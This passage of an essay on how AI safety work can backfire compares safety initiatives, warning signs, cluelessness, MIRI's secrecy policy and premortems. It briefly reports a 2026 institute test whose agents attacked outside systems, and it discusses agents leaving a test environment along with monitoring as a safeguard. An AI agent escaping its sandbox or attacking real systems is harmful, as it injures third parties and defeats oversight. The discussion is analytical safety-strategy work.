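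FLI's conference also has at least one critic. Quotewise, a collection of quotations and therefore a weak source, attributes to Yudkowsky the complaint that a conference about the risk of AI disaster had produced OpenAI, and he presumably meant this one. Musk attended the conference, and Altman proposed the laboratory to him less than five months later. But Hassabis had also been telling Musk about superintelligence, so Musk might have backed the laboratory without the conference. FLI also republished Alexander's essay against OpenAI's plans on the day it came out. If Yudkowsky is right, the conference belongs in the first table, even though it is the best-documented success in the comparison group.

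The research agenda has the same problem. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues described five problems that researchers could start on at once, using the example of an office cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to clean faster, or switch off its vision so that it found no mess. They avoided discussing superintelligence, which they thought led to needless speculation, so the attention sign is mostly absent. The knowledge sign is clearly present, because they expected progress on these problems to help people build "increasingly useful, relevant, and important AI systems".

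Critics at the time mostly thought such work was premature and compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. An interviewer for the Future of Life Institute (2016), introducing a conversation with Amodei, found this a strange reason not to plan ahead. Raji and Dobbe (2024) later argued in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* that the agenda was too narrow. They looked at accidents such as the death of a pedestrian hit by one of Uber's self-driving cars. Uber's managers could check whether test drivers were paying attention but rarely did, and American investigators blamed the company's safety culture. An agenda about technical flaws would miss this problem, but that doesn't mean it would increase the risk.

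Karnofsky (2016) welcomed the agenda in a post of the same name, though four of the agenda's six authors were friends and advisers of his organisation. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) credits the agenda with helping to make several research directions more concrete. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers and found that the number published each year had grown since 2016. They assume that the spread of deep learning partly explains the growth, so nobody can say how much the agenda or FLI's grants added.

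One of the five problems, scalable oversight, is how to train a system when people can only occasionally check what it does. RLHF became one answer, and four of the agenda's authors went on to work on it or to cofound Anthropic. Whether the agenda was harmless therefore depends on how many of these later developments one counts as part of it.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement shows the attention warning sign. It also shows the incentives warning sign, because companies that sell AI could use their support for the statement as publicity.

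Critics said that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people. According to the abstract, quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present effects on society, or its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it and no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence against distraction among ordinary readers, though the experiments didn't measure how legislators divide their time.

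Talk of extinction may still do little good. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Those about existential risk mobilised people least in every demographic group, while those about risks to jobs and children did best. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that talk of extinction may also create resistance to safety measures among people who don't believe the predictions.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* raises the more serious possibility that an attack was a foreseeable result of how AI safety people warned about the risks. The alleged attacker had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat of PauseAI, an activist group that condemned the violence. The article's criticism covers years of campaigning, and nobody can assign a share of it to the one-sentence statement from 2023. None of this research examines whether anyone who read the statement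 decided to build powerful AI, which is what the attention sign is about.

The last comparison case is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government created in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It shows two warning signs. It drew officials' attention to powerful AI, and it relies on companies for voluntary access to their models, which gives it a reason not to upset them. Neither sign was related to what went wrong in its July 2026 test. The institute may well be useful overall, but a table with one row per action can't easily show both that usefulness and the problem in the test.

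| Action | Signs visible beforehand | Warning at the time | Evidence on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's conference and grants (2015) | Attention, knowledge, incentives, irreversibility | Specific and public, from one of the funders | Many papers and workshops, possible help in starting OpenAI |
| Research agenda by Amodei and colleagues (2016) | Knowledge, irreversibility | Critics called it premature, not harmful | Later researchers built on it, including some who worked on RLHF |
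| Statement on extinction risk (2023) | Attention, incentives | General and public, about distraction | Experiments found no distraction, and nobody has measured its effect on AI companies |
| UK AI Security Institute (2023) | Attention, incentives | None well known | Tests of frontier models, and one test whose agents attacked outsiders |

The research agenda shows exactly the same signs as RLHF research, the copy of GPT-2 and the induction-heads paper. The 2023 statement and the institute show the same signs as the 2026 campaign. Anyone who only checks which signs are present must therefore flag every action in each group or none of them. Telling the actions apart requires judging how strong a sign is, and the signs come with no scale for that.

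Comparing the two tables doesn't give a false alarm rate, because the first lists actions that people criticised and the second lists actions chosen for showing warning signs and having few critics. The comparison group shows that false alarms of this kind can happen, but measuring how common they are would require a sample of ordinary safety projects, most of which are unknown outside the field.

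### Which signs can fail a test

A sign is informative only if some plans don't show it. The table compares three imaginary signs, again assuming that 10% of actions reverse.

| Kind of sign | Present in reversals | Present in other actions | Chance that a flagged action reverses | Chance that an unflagged action reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately specific | 80% | 40% | 18% | 4% |
| Fits nearly everything | 95% | 90% | 10.5% | 5% |
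| Narrow | 20% | 4% | 36% | 8.5% |

One sign appears in more reversals than any other, but it fits nearly every project, so it is the weakest evidence that a particular one will backfire. The narrow sign appears in only one reversal in five, but a project that shows it deserves real suspicion.

Control comes closest to a narrow sign. One can test for it by asking a project's backers whether they would still support the plan if they knew they would later lose every vote. Open Philanthropy could hardly have said yes about its board seat without changing its stated case for the grant, although it might have achieved something through persuasion alone. The research agenda passes easily because it could be useful without anyone having control over others.

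The sign loses this precision when it is applied more broadly. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* extends the warning to practically everyone except perhaps the American president, and adds that each failure tempts people to seek more control. The warning may be good advice, but read broadly, it covers most laws and many campaigns.

Control is also the only sign that appears in the first table but not the second. This is weak evidence, because if its three cases were distributed randomly among the fifteen actions, all three would land in the first table 36% of the time.

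Without measurement, the knowledge sign fits almost any technical research. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* proposes that research should improve safety by more than it would have improved by default, a standard that a project can fail. *Safetywashing* recommends that developers of new safety tests report how closely the scores follow general capability.

Without measurements, people tend to judge an action in whichever way suits them. *What just happened?* argues that anyone can find a reason why their research matters, because there are so many ways the future could go, or the past could have gone without them. It describes extremely motivated reasoning of this kind inside AGI companies. Critics can likewise nearly always imagine how a piece of safety research could lead to a stronger model.

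The attention sign applies to almost any public remark about dangerous AI. A narrower version would apply only when the audience includes people who could afford to build powerful AI and hadn't already decided to. It would probably apply to the Puerto Rico conference, because Musk was there and had no AI laboratory. It mostly wouldn't apply to the nonprofit's 2023 statement, because few investors were still unaware that AI mattered six months after ChatGPT's release.

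Any organisation that needs money has financial incentives, so this sign does little to separate harmful actions from useful ones until someone identifies who will pay and which promise will become expensive to keep. People also disagree about whether money causes the problem or helps solve it. Ngo blames the influence of power and money for the failure of the community's norms, and *Pragmatisation the way forward* recommends in reply that the field work with both.

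Irreversibility is easy to check, but it barely helps predict whether an action will do harm. A safety technique that works is just as impossible to withdraw from circulation as one that helps a reckless company. Irreversibility does affect how long a mistake would last, so it belongs in the estimate of the stakes rather than among the signs of likely harm.

Counting signs can also mean counting the same fact twice. Nine of the fifteen actions show the knowledge sign, and eight of those are also irreversible because people published the results. An action with two signs from the first row of the table would have a 31% chance of reversing if the signs were independent, but an 18% chance, the same as with one sign, if the second always accompanied the first.

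### What the signs missed

Every action in the first table showed at least one of the five signs, but several did damage, or allegedly did, in a way that none of the signs describes. The hacking tests are the clearest example. Irreversibility made the damage worse once the agents had reached real systems, but checking for it wouldn't have shown how they might get there. A commenter on *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* comes much closer to describing this problem, noting that security software has a long history of introducing weaknesses of its own because it needs privileged access to the systems it protects. The commenter expects safety processes for AI to carry some of the same risks.

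The signs also don't cover backlash. The attention sign concerns listeners who want to build AI, but the 2026 campaign allegedly did harm through listeners who wanted to stop its backers from getting their laws passed. Two other gaps are safety-washing and Dai's argument that a real improvement in safety can bring a release forward, which may be the strongest charge against RLHF.

A warning sign can also correctly predict harm by luck. The incentives sign applied to Epoch AI when it took OpenAI's money, and some of its staff later left to found Mechanize, but money doesn't explain at least one of those departures well.

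One could add a sign for each of these routes, but each added sign creates more false alarms. Suppose each sign appears independently in 20% of the actions that do no net harm. With five signs, 67% of those actions would show at least one, and with ten signs, 89% would.

### How much fifteen cases can prove

Even if the signs were as good as in the worked example, fifteen cases would be too few to confirm it. By a standard statistical calculation, a study would need about 23 reversals and 23 other actions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 40%. If one action in ten reverses, researchers would have to judge about 230 actions to find 23 reversals.

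That calculation assumes that the judges know which actions reversed. Suppose they are right only 75% of the time, which may be too high given how long Christiano and Habryka argued about RLHF. Most of the actions they label harmful will then be harmless, because harmless actions are much more common. The signs would appear in 50% of the actions labelled harmful and 41% of the others, rather than the true 80% and 40%. The study would need more than 500 actions with each label.

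The fifteen cases also aren't independent evidence. Besides the founding of OpenAI, the first table lists ten actions, and at least eight of them would not have happened in the same form without the company. OpenAI hosted the work on RLHF and scaling laws, trained the model that the students copied, accepted the board grant and paid for FrontierMath. Its former staff founded Anthropic, which published the induction-heads paper and made the pledge to pause. If founding OpenAI was a mistake, the table partly counts that mistake nine times. Evidence that it wasn't a mistake would weaken the case against several of the other actions.

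The record of warnings has a similar bias. People remember Alexander's essay because OpenAI became important. OpenAI publicly feared that GPT-2 would be widely abused. That warning was at least as specific as Alexander's, and it mostly didn't come true. Nobody keeps a list of failed warnings, so the ones people still quote make critics look more perceptive than they were.

Funders could provide a much fairer sample, because they know about every project they paid for, including the unremarkable ones. Someone could score the original proposals for the five signs without knowing the results, and someone else could judge the results without seeing the scores. Open Philanthropy had the start of such a record for FLI's 37 projects, with a rough opinion on many of them. But it mostly avoided naming individual projects to protect people's reputations, so outsiders can't match the signs to the results.

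## The cost of too much caution

A decision not to act also has a counterfactual effect. If a group drops a project that would have reduced AI risk, the risk ends up higher than it would have been. People who hold back for fear of doing harm usually mean to reduce risk, so if holding back increases it, that is also a sign reversal. This kind is harder to notice because people rarely write critical histories of safety tests that were never built.

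People also lose the chance to learn from a project when it is dropped. In their EA Global talk (2018), Dalton and Vollmer counted skills and information among the good indirect effects of starting projects, since one group's findings can help many others. Delay can be dangerous too. Christiano argued that withholding RLHF would have led to a more abrupt advance later.

### When to drop a plan

A reasonable rule is to abandon an action only if its expected harm exceeds its expected benefit, and only after checking whether a smaller change would remove the harm.

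Suppose a team wants to publish a test that detects deception in AI models. The plan shows the knowledge sign, because the accompanying code could help companies train more capable models. The test does 10 units of good if it works and 60 units of harm if it backfires, and the chance of backfire is 18%, the figure for a flagged action in the earlier example. Publishing everything is then worth

0.82 × 10 − 0.18 × 60 = 8.2 − 10.8 = −2.6.

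The team should drop this plan. But suppose it can publish the test without the code, which costs 1 unit of benefit in every case and reduces the chance of backfire to 6%. That is worth

0.94 × 10 − 0.06 × 60 − 1 = 9.4 − 3.6 − 1 = +4.8.

The flagged action should therefore go ahead in a changed form. A team that stopped after the first calculation would have lost 4.8 units.

If a backfire did only 20 units of harm, even the original plan would be worth +4.6. Over 100 projects like this one, a funder that rejected every flagged project would prevent 18 × 20 = 360 units of harm and give up 82 × 10 = 820 units of benefit. It would also never learn which 82 projects were false alarms, because it couldn't observe how a rejected project would have turned out.

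### Who listens to the warnings

General warnings that an action could backfire mostly stop people who read them and take them seriously, and the people who most need them may do neither.

Suppose ten groups are planning AI projects. Five are careful, with projects that have an expected value of +4 each, and five are careless, with projects that have an expected value of −1 each. The total is +15, or +1.5 per project. If three careful groups read a warning that projects can backfire and withdraw, the total falls to +3, or about +0.4 per remaining project. If the same warning had stopped three careless groups instead, the total would have risen to +18.

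Dalton and Vollmer seem to have worried about encouraging too much caution. They told their EA Global audience that anyone who now thought they were unusually likely to coordinate well and notice such dangers should probably go ahead. Dalton added, a little glibly, that being in the room was a good sign. They also complained that people tend to simplify these discussions to "don't do projects", when the useful question is usually how to do a project well.

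There is little evidence on whether careful people withdraw more often. The philosopher Hilary Greaves observed in *Cluelessness* (2016) that many people who would otherwise be drawn to effective altruism give no significant part of their income, because they want more confidence that their donations do good. Others, she wrote, give far less than they would without these doubts. But she gave no figures, and she was writing about donors to charity in general. In AI, Leahy asked for objections to releasing his copy of GPT-2 and then decided against it, while two students released theirs. This is consistent with careful people withdrawing more often, although the students' release did no obvious harm.

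The argument also assumes that scrupulous people have better projects. They probably do on average, but OpenAI's founders also took the danger of AI seriously, and some critics think they increased it.

### MIRI stops publishing by default

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced a policy of "nondisclosed-by-default" research (Soares, 2018, *2018 Update*). Most of its results would stay private unless MIRI decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

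MIRI was working on what it called deconfusion, clarifying ideas such as optimisation until people can think about them without talking nonsense. Soares thought it was very hard to predict whether success would also speed up AI. The results might resemble interval arithmetic, which gives an upper and a lower bound for each calculation, making errors easier to control but computers no faster. Or they might resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to the discovery of methods that can. Soares thought MIRI should publish the first kind of result as widely as possible, but he was much less sure about the second.

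He also thought that worrying about capabilities was already damaging the research. Many MIRI researchers, himself included, avoided having ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. The new policy let them have an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to share. Self-reports like these are weak evidence, but they suggest that caution can leave a research group with fewer ideas as well as fewer publications.

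Soares had other reasons too. Writing for outsiders took time, and he doubted they would get much from half-finished ideas. A reader who shared the announcement in *On MIRI's new research directions* thought the gain in focus made the policy sensible.

Soares expected MIRI's secrecy policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get useful criticism. Other researchers would miss out on its insights, and keeping secrets would cause social and practical problems. He still expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research overall.

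Early signs were mixed. A fundraiser that opened a few days after the announcement raised $946,981 from 345 donors, passing its first target of $500,000 but missing its second of $1.2 million (MIRI 2018). In its review of the year, MIRI said recruitment was going increasingly well and that it would most likely make six to eight hires by the end of 2019. But most of the year under review came before the announcement, and nobody knows what donors would have given without it.

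Later accounts were less favourable. In December 2020 MIRI said that the research it had started in 2017 had largely failed. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, wrote in 2021 that before she left in 2017 the institute had already told staff not to ask each other what they were working on. If so, secrecy cut researchers off from colleagues as well as outsiders. MIRI has since turned to policy and outreach. In a comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, a reader welcomed the change but wondered whether staff hired for technical work could make the switch.

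When MIRI announced the policy, OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, told Axios that it would at least generate data about the consequences of such a step (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018). It has generated very little, because it kept most of the evidence private. Withholding the results may have prevented a lot of harm if they were dangerous, but it prevented none if they were useless to people building AI. Had they been published, outside critics might have found the faults in the research sooner, or might have ignored it. MIRI could settle part of this by publishing more of the old results and asking independent engineers whether they would have been useful in 2018, but it would still not know which researchers it had failed to attract.

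MIRI followed the decision rule by changing how it handled its research instead of abandoning it. But because it kept results secret by default, it could skip comparing harm and benefit for each one. Hobbhahn and Chan later proposed differential publishing, which would have required that comparison.

### When the sign may be unknowable

The decision rule is useful only if someone can estimate the harm and the benefit. Philosophers use the word *cluelessness* for the worry that nobody can estimate them, because an action's remote effects may matter far more than the ones we can foresee.

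Greaves distinguishes a simple version of the problem from a complex one. In the simple version, you help an old lady across the road and delay some strangers by a few seconds. This changes which children people conceive, and what those children and their descendants do will matter far more than the crossing. The remote effects are unlikely to cancel out. If 10,000 effects are each equally likely to add or subtract one unit, the total will be about 80 units from zero on average. But you have no more reason to expect a good total than a bad one, so the expected value of helping her stays the same, and you should help.

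In the complex version, there are specific reasons to expect both large remote benefits and large remote harms, with no clear way to weigh them. For example, bed nets save children from malaria, which affects population size. There are reasonable arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad, and either effect could exceed the direct benefit. One can't just assume that the remote benefits and harms cancel out.

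AI policy has the same problem. In an interview with Helen Toner excerpted in *Quotes*, Wiblin said that well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI between 0.1% and 50%. Restricting AI to a few people might reduce that danger but make it easier for them to seize power. Suppose a policy cuts the risk of losing control by a tenth and adds one percentage point to the risk of an equally bad seizure of power. If the risk of losing control is 50%, the policy reduces the total danger by 4 percentage points. If it is 0.1%, the policy increases the danger by 0.99 points. The policy reduces the total danger only if the risk of losing control is above 10%, a threshold well within the range of informed opinion.

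DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that the problem is even worse, because we can't conceive of many of the futures that matter. He would call one strategy better than another only if it did better under every set of probabilities that the evidence allows. By that standard, neither adopting nor rejecting the policy in the example is better. He therefore considers any verdict on AI safety work arbitrary, because it depends on which probabilities someone happens to choose.

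In June 2026, DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, a post that shares its title with Greaves's paper, asked readers for critiques. Several replies followed.

- *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* says we might learn indirectly what a better-informed judge would conclude, without listing every consequence ourselves. Patients do this when they trust a drug they don't understand. But they can rely on what happened to earlier patients, and there is no such record for effects over millions of years.
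- *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* points out that doing nothing is also doing something, and suggests a less demanding standard than agreement under every set of probabilities.
- dan.pandori (2026), in *The Learning Trap*, built a simulation to test the claim that agents who act on their best guesses do better than agents who refuse to compare such options. A simulation can show which habit works in a world whose outcomes its designer can score, but DiGiovanni's argument is about outcomes that nobody can score.

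Another reader, in *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip*, asked for a clear case in which a new consideration had turned a confident "good" into a confident "bad". DiGiovanni had offered the example of early efforts to raise awareness of the danger from AGI, which presumably seemed robustly good at the time, but the reader guessed that most people involved had been unsure even then.

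Philosophers disagree about how serious a problem cluelessness is. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is worse than she thinks. Greaves notes that choosing a job or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, yet most people do both without being paralysed by doubt. Either too much doubt about charity is also a mistake, or her account hasn't identified why charity feels different from these decisions.

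Karnofsky accepts much of the worry but still works at Anthropic. In *Quotes* he says he has heard many stories of people who do great safety work but annoy the wrong person, which "might be the reason we all go extinct". His choice makes sense given his view that the field's work as a whole would probably have better than 51/49 odds of doing good, though DiGiovanni would call those odds arbitrary too.

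### Backfire as a standard objection

Many critics of reform have been much more confident than DiGiovanni that they could tell whether an action would help or harm. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), the economist Albert Hirschman showed that opponents of reform had argued since the French Revolution that trying to push society in one direction will move it in the opposite one. He called this the perversity thesis. In 1833 an English essayist wrote that the Poor Laws, which were supposed to relieve distress, had been its "arch-creator". In 1984 the American writer Charles Murray said much the same about welfare.

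Acting on a claim that a measure will backfire can itself do harm. In 1834 Parliament restricted poor relief to workhouses to stop it from encouraging idleness. Conditions there were meant to deter people from asking for help. Critics at the time said the workhouses separated families and made inmates wear special clothing. The law led to riots and, according to Hirschman, discredited the argument behind it for a long time.

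Hirschman accepted that policies sometimes backfire, but he thought a side effect usually cancels only part of the benefit. For example, drivers with seat belts may take more risks. If belts cut deaths per crash by 40% and drivers have 10% more crashes, deaths still fall by 34%. Crashes would have to rise by about 67% to cancel the whole benefit.

He also checked one claim of backfire himself. Most local accounts said that a 1936 Colombian land reform had hurt the tenants it was meant to help by leading landowners to evict them. After studying the records, he concluded that critics had maligned the law and that it had achieved several useful things.

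However, his main reason for expecting backfire to be rare applies only partly to AI. He thought governments make policy in small, repeated steps, so they can notice and correct mistakes. This may also be true of safety tests that a company runs every few months, but not of the founding of OpenAI, which happened once and whose effect people still dispute.

A critic in the Mises Review objected that almost any argument against a proposal takes one of Hirschman's forms, unless it attacks the proposal's aims. The critic is right, so recognising the form of an argument doesn't refute it. More usefully, Sunstein (2022) argues in *The rhetoric of reaction redux* that people should test claims of backfire, because they are sometimes true but often "evidence-free speculations". He adds that people more readily believe a reform will fail if they want it to.

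He discusses a claim by two legal scholars, Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes, that enrolling workers in a pension automatically can reduce total saving, because people who would have chosen a higher rate stay at the low default. Suppose half the workers would have joined on their own and saved 8% of their pay, while automatic enrolment gets 90% to save 3%. If they all earn the same, average saving falls from 4% of pay to 2.7%. A test needs a claim like this one, which specifies the intended benefit and the side effect in the same units, so that data could show it to be wrong.

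People who claim that AI safety work backfires should try to do the same. If a critic says that publishing research speeds up AI, and that keeping it secret does too because rivals then race harder, they can object to any publication policy. One effect may well be larger, but the critic has to say which and why. Habryka did better in his argument about RLHF, because he estimated how many weeks were lost and asked for examples that would have counted against his claim.

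## Methods for finding backfire before acting

The warning signs show a team where to look for harm, but not how the harm would happen or what to change. Before acting, a team can also hold a premortem, map how the plan could do harm, ask informed outsiders to review the plan, and write down what would make the team stop. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from business, psychology and public health. No published experiment seems to have tested any of them on AI strategy.

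### Premortems

In a *premortem*, a team assumes that its plan has already failed and explains why. The exercise needs a draft plan and the people who know that plan best. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) gives the steps.

1. The team hears the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every possible reason, especially reasons they would normally be too polite to mention.
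4. Each person in turn reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all.
5. The manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing software for military planners. A man who had been silent throughout a long meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

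A project can fail without doing any harm. To look for ways it could backfire, the leader should therefore replace the announcement that the project has failed with "We did everything we planned, and the risk from AI is now higher than if we had never started."

In a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, people who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. Klein cited the study as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. But Collins points out in *The premortem* that the researchers counted the reasons without assessing their quality, so the extra reasons could all be wrong.

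In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem. According to Collins, 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five procedures. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons did. But Klein helped test his own method, and lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident to begin with.

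A 2016 experiment by Gallop and colleagues, which Collins also describes, is more useful because it measured what people found. The researchers randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either premortems or brainstorming. The teams had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Judges who didn't know which method a team had used scored the results. The premortem teams found more risks that were creative and plausible, and were better at spotting the unlikely, serious ones that people had missed in the real project. But the experiment was small, since 101 people make only 17 to 25 teams of that size.

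There is less evidence that premortems change what people do. In *Improving Planning*, Peabody's 2017 thesis, 52 Army cadets worked in teams on six field exercises and committed fewer fouls when they used premortems. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) studied 2,345 people who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced their confidence, but also led them to blame imagined failures on things they couldn't control, such as bad luck. Premortems did not make them more likely to act to improve their results.

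Listing reasons for failure may not make forecasts more accurate. *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty et al., 2010) asked lawyers how likely they were to achieve their goals in real cases. The lawyers were overconfident, and those who first listed reasons they might fail were no better calibrated.

A team can guard against excuses by requiring every reason to include something the team could have done differently. For example, "A rival company panicked" would become "we announced our results without asking how rivals would react".

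A premortem may not need a meeting. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) compared students who did one alone with students who did one in a group, and found no significant difference in how much their confidence fell. With only 43 students, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### Dark logic models

Planners often draw a *logic model*, a diagram that links a project's resources and activities to its intended benefits. A *dark logic model* does the same for possible harms. Chris Bonell and other public health researchers proposed the method in 2015.

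Writing down beforehand how an action might do harm could help evaluators decide what data to collect. An English youth programme gave 13- to 15-year-olds extra education, sports and mentoring, partly to reduce teenage pregnancy. Evaluators compared 27 programme sites with 27 similar areas and found nearly four times as many pregnancies among girls in the programme. They hadn't assigned the sites at random, and many participants dropped out of the study, so the programme may not have caused the whole difference. But because nobody had written down how the programme might do harm, the evaluators hadn't collected the data to test possible explanations.

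To draw a dark logic model, a team starts with its ordinary logic model and works through these steps.

1. *Ask how people will respond to the rules and money around them.* The youth programme had recruitment targets. Staff could meet them by taking pupils whose schools sent them instead of to lessons, and those pupils may have felt labelled as troublemakers.
2. *Compare the plan with similar projects*, including some that helped and some that did harm.
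3. *Consult people who know the local conditions.*
4. *Draw each plausible route to harm*, and decide what to change or measure at each link.

Researchers have shown that teams can look for backfire before acting. *Communities in charge of alcohol (CICA)*, the plan for a trial of volunteer alcohol advisers, includes a dark logic model based on Bonell's approach. *Hospital at home (virtual wards)* (Yahya, Cooper and Nazar, 2025) builds one for hospital care at home from documents, 12 interviews and a focus group of four. All 12 interviewees were professionals, and seven were pharmacists. Patients, who bear much of the risk, might have produced a different model.

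Neither example shows that the diagrams predicted real harms or made a project safer. The second step is particularly hard in AI strategy because people still disagree about which past projects did harm.

### Reviewers with nothing to gain

For an outside review, the team gives its plan, contracts and harm diagram to a few people who understand the subject and have no stake in the decision. Before talking to the others, each reviewer writes down whether the plan could do serious harm, how, and what would change their mind. The team then has to answer each objection in writing or change the plan.

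William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's alignment teams for three years before resigning, recommends in *Principles for the AGI Race* that decisions with a risk of disaster should at least involve people without a conflict of interest. He counts more than financial conflicts, because he thinks people who have put a lot of time into building something and making it safe can't be trusted to think critically about its dangers. By that standard, an organisation's own safety researchers aren't independent reviewers.

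Saunders also argues that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. A team making the case for an action should include the harms to the rest of society, examine harms as rigorously as benefits, and submit its case to independent reviewers. He suggests that benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms are not enough, but that benefits ten times as large might be, if the team is confident that it hasn't made a tenfold error. He says he fears the harms from acting more than those from not acting, because some failures are unrecoverable. But not acting can also lead to unrecoverable harm, if the project would have prevented a disaster.

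An invented example shows how much reviewers' independence can affect the value of their approval. Suppose a plan has an 18% chance of backfiring. Independent reviewers approve 90% of good plans and 30% of harmful ones, while reviewers who hope for work from the funder approve 98% of good plans and 80% of harmful ones. Approval from the independent reviewers lowers the estimated chance of backfire to about 7%, while approval from the others lowers it only to about 15%.

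Informed people can also reject a good idea. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, who realised in 1847 that doctors could save patients by cleaning their hands. Infections on his unit fell sharply, but after a series of conflicts the hospital demoted him and doctors abandoned the practice. His colleagues had a personal stake in the question, since accepting his idea meant accepting that they had been infecting patients.

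### Stopping conditions

A useful stopping condition specifies an observable sign, who must check for it, and what happens if it appears. A team should write the condition down before starting, when stopping is still easy and nobody has a failing project to defend.

Saunders recommends that anyone who justifies a dangerous project by saying that a worse actor might otherwise get there first write down when that reason would no longer apply, for instance because their lead is large enough. He thinks people who joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler should have left once Germany was no longer likely to build a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat did resign, but the project continued. Saunders doesn't expect an AI company to close at that point, but suggests it could stop making its models more capable and work on making them more reliable.

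Thresholds aren't enough on their own. According to Saunders, the first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, defined a "Critical" level of risk but didn't specify whether the company would release a model that reached it. He and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI committed not to release such models unless it could reduce the risk. But the chief executive would still decide whether a model was safe enough, and could overrule the internal advisory group.

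Medical trials often rely on an independent committee to judge whether they should stop early. In 1989, such a committee's advice led to the early end of part of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, because patients taking either of two drugs meant to prevent fatal heart rhythms were dying at more than twice the rate of patients taking a placebo. AI strategy has no placebo group and no similar count of deaths, so its stopping conditions must rely on earlier and less certain evidence. These conditions can also be easy to remove, as when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

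### One question for each warning sign

A question that must be answered with a percentage or a contract clause leaves a team less room to be vague than "could our incentives change?"

| Warning sign | Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Who will hear about this, could afford to build powerful AI and isn't already doing so? | A list of names |
| Knowledge | How much better does a model get at other tasks if we train it on what we plan to publish? | Scores before and after training |
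| Control | Who can remove us, and by what vote? | A clause in the contract or charter |
| Incentives | What share of our budget comes from people this work could embarrass? | A percentage from the accounts |
| Irreversibility | If we change our minds in a month, what can we take back? | A list of what would stay public |

### A frontier company offers to pay for a test

Suppose a nonprofit with a budget of $2.5 million a year wants to give governments early warning of what AI agents can do. A frontier company offers it another $1.5 million a year to build 500 hard tasks, such as repairing a large program, with software that grades the results. The company would receive all the tasks and answers, and the nonprofit would later publish them. The company could delay publication of any score by 90 days, or cancel with 30 days' notice.

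The nonprofit starts with the five questions. Everyone on its launch list already works on AI, so attention isn't a serious concern. But when its staff train a small model on 100 draft tasks, the model's success rate on unrelated tasks rises from 20% to 27%, and nobody could take back the tasks once they were published. The company can end the project without a vote of the nonprofit's board, and would supply 37.5% of its budget.

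The staff then hold a premortem and draw the routes to harm.

| Route to harm | Change to the plan |
|---|---|
| The company trains on the tasks, its agents improve faster, and everyone has less time to prepare | The nonprofit keeps the tasks private and runs the test itself |
| The company advertises a good score as proof of safety, and officials relax | Each score comes with a statement that it measures ability, not safety |
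| An agent leaves the test and attacks a real system | The test has no internet access, and someone monitors every run |
| The nonprofit needs the money and holds back an embarrassing score | The company pays $500,000 a year in advance, 12.5% of the budget, and can't delay scores. Other funders supply the rest |

The nonprofit would also disclose the funding from the start, unlike Epoch AI with FrontierMath.

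During the premortem, an engineer writes that the company read the private tasks anyway, because its model ran on its own servers, which logged every request. The nonprofit adds a requirement that the company delete these logs, although it can't easily check that the company does so.

Next, the nonprofit estimates the harm from the first route under the original offer. It puts the chance that a developer trains on the tasks at 60%, the chance that this noticeably speeds up AI at 30%, and the harm if it does at 60 units. The expected harm is 0.6 × 0.3 × 60 = 10.8 units, against a benefit of 12. The benefit is about 1.1 times the harm, a ratio Saunders considers too low.

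Staff estimate a 5% chance that a developer would train on the tasks if they were private. An outside reviewer who has trained agents and has no ties to the company thinks 10% is more realistic because of the server records. She also suggests using only 100 tasks, which would give a developer a fifth as much to train on but widen the margin of error on a score near 50% from about 4 points to about 10. The nonprofit assumes the harm would also fall to a fifth, or 12 units.

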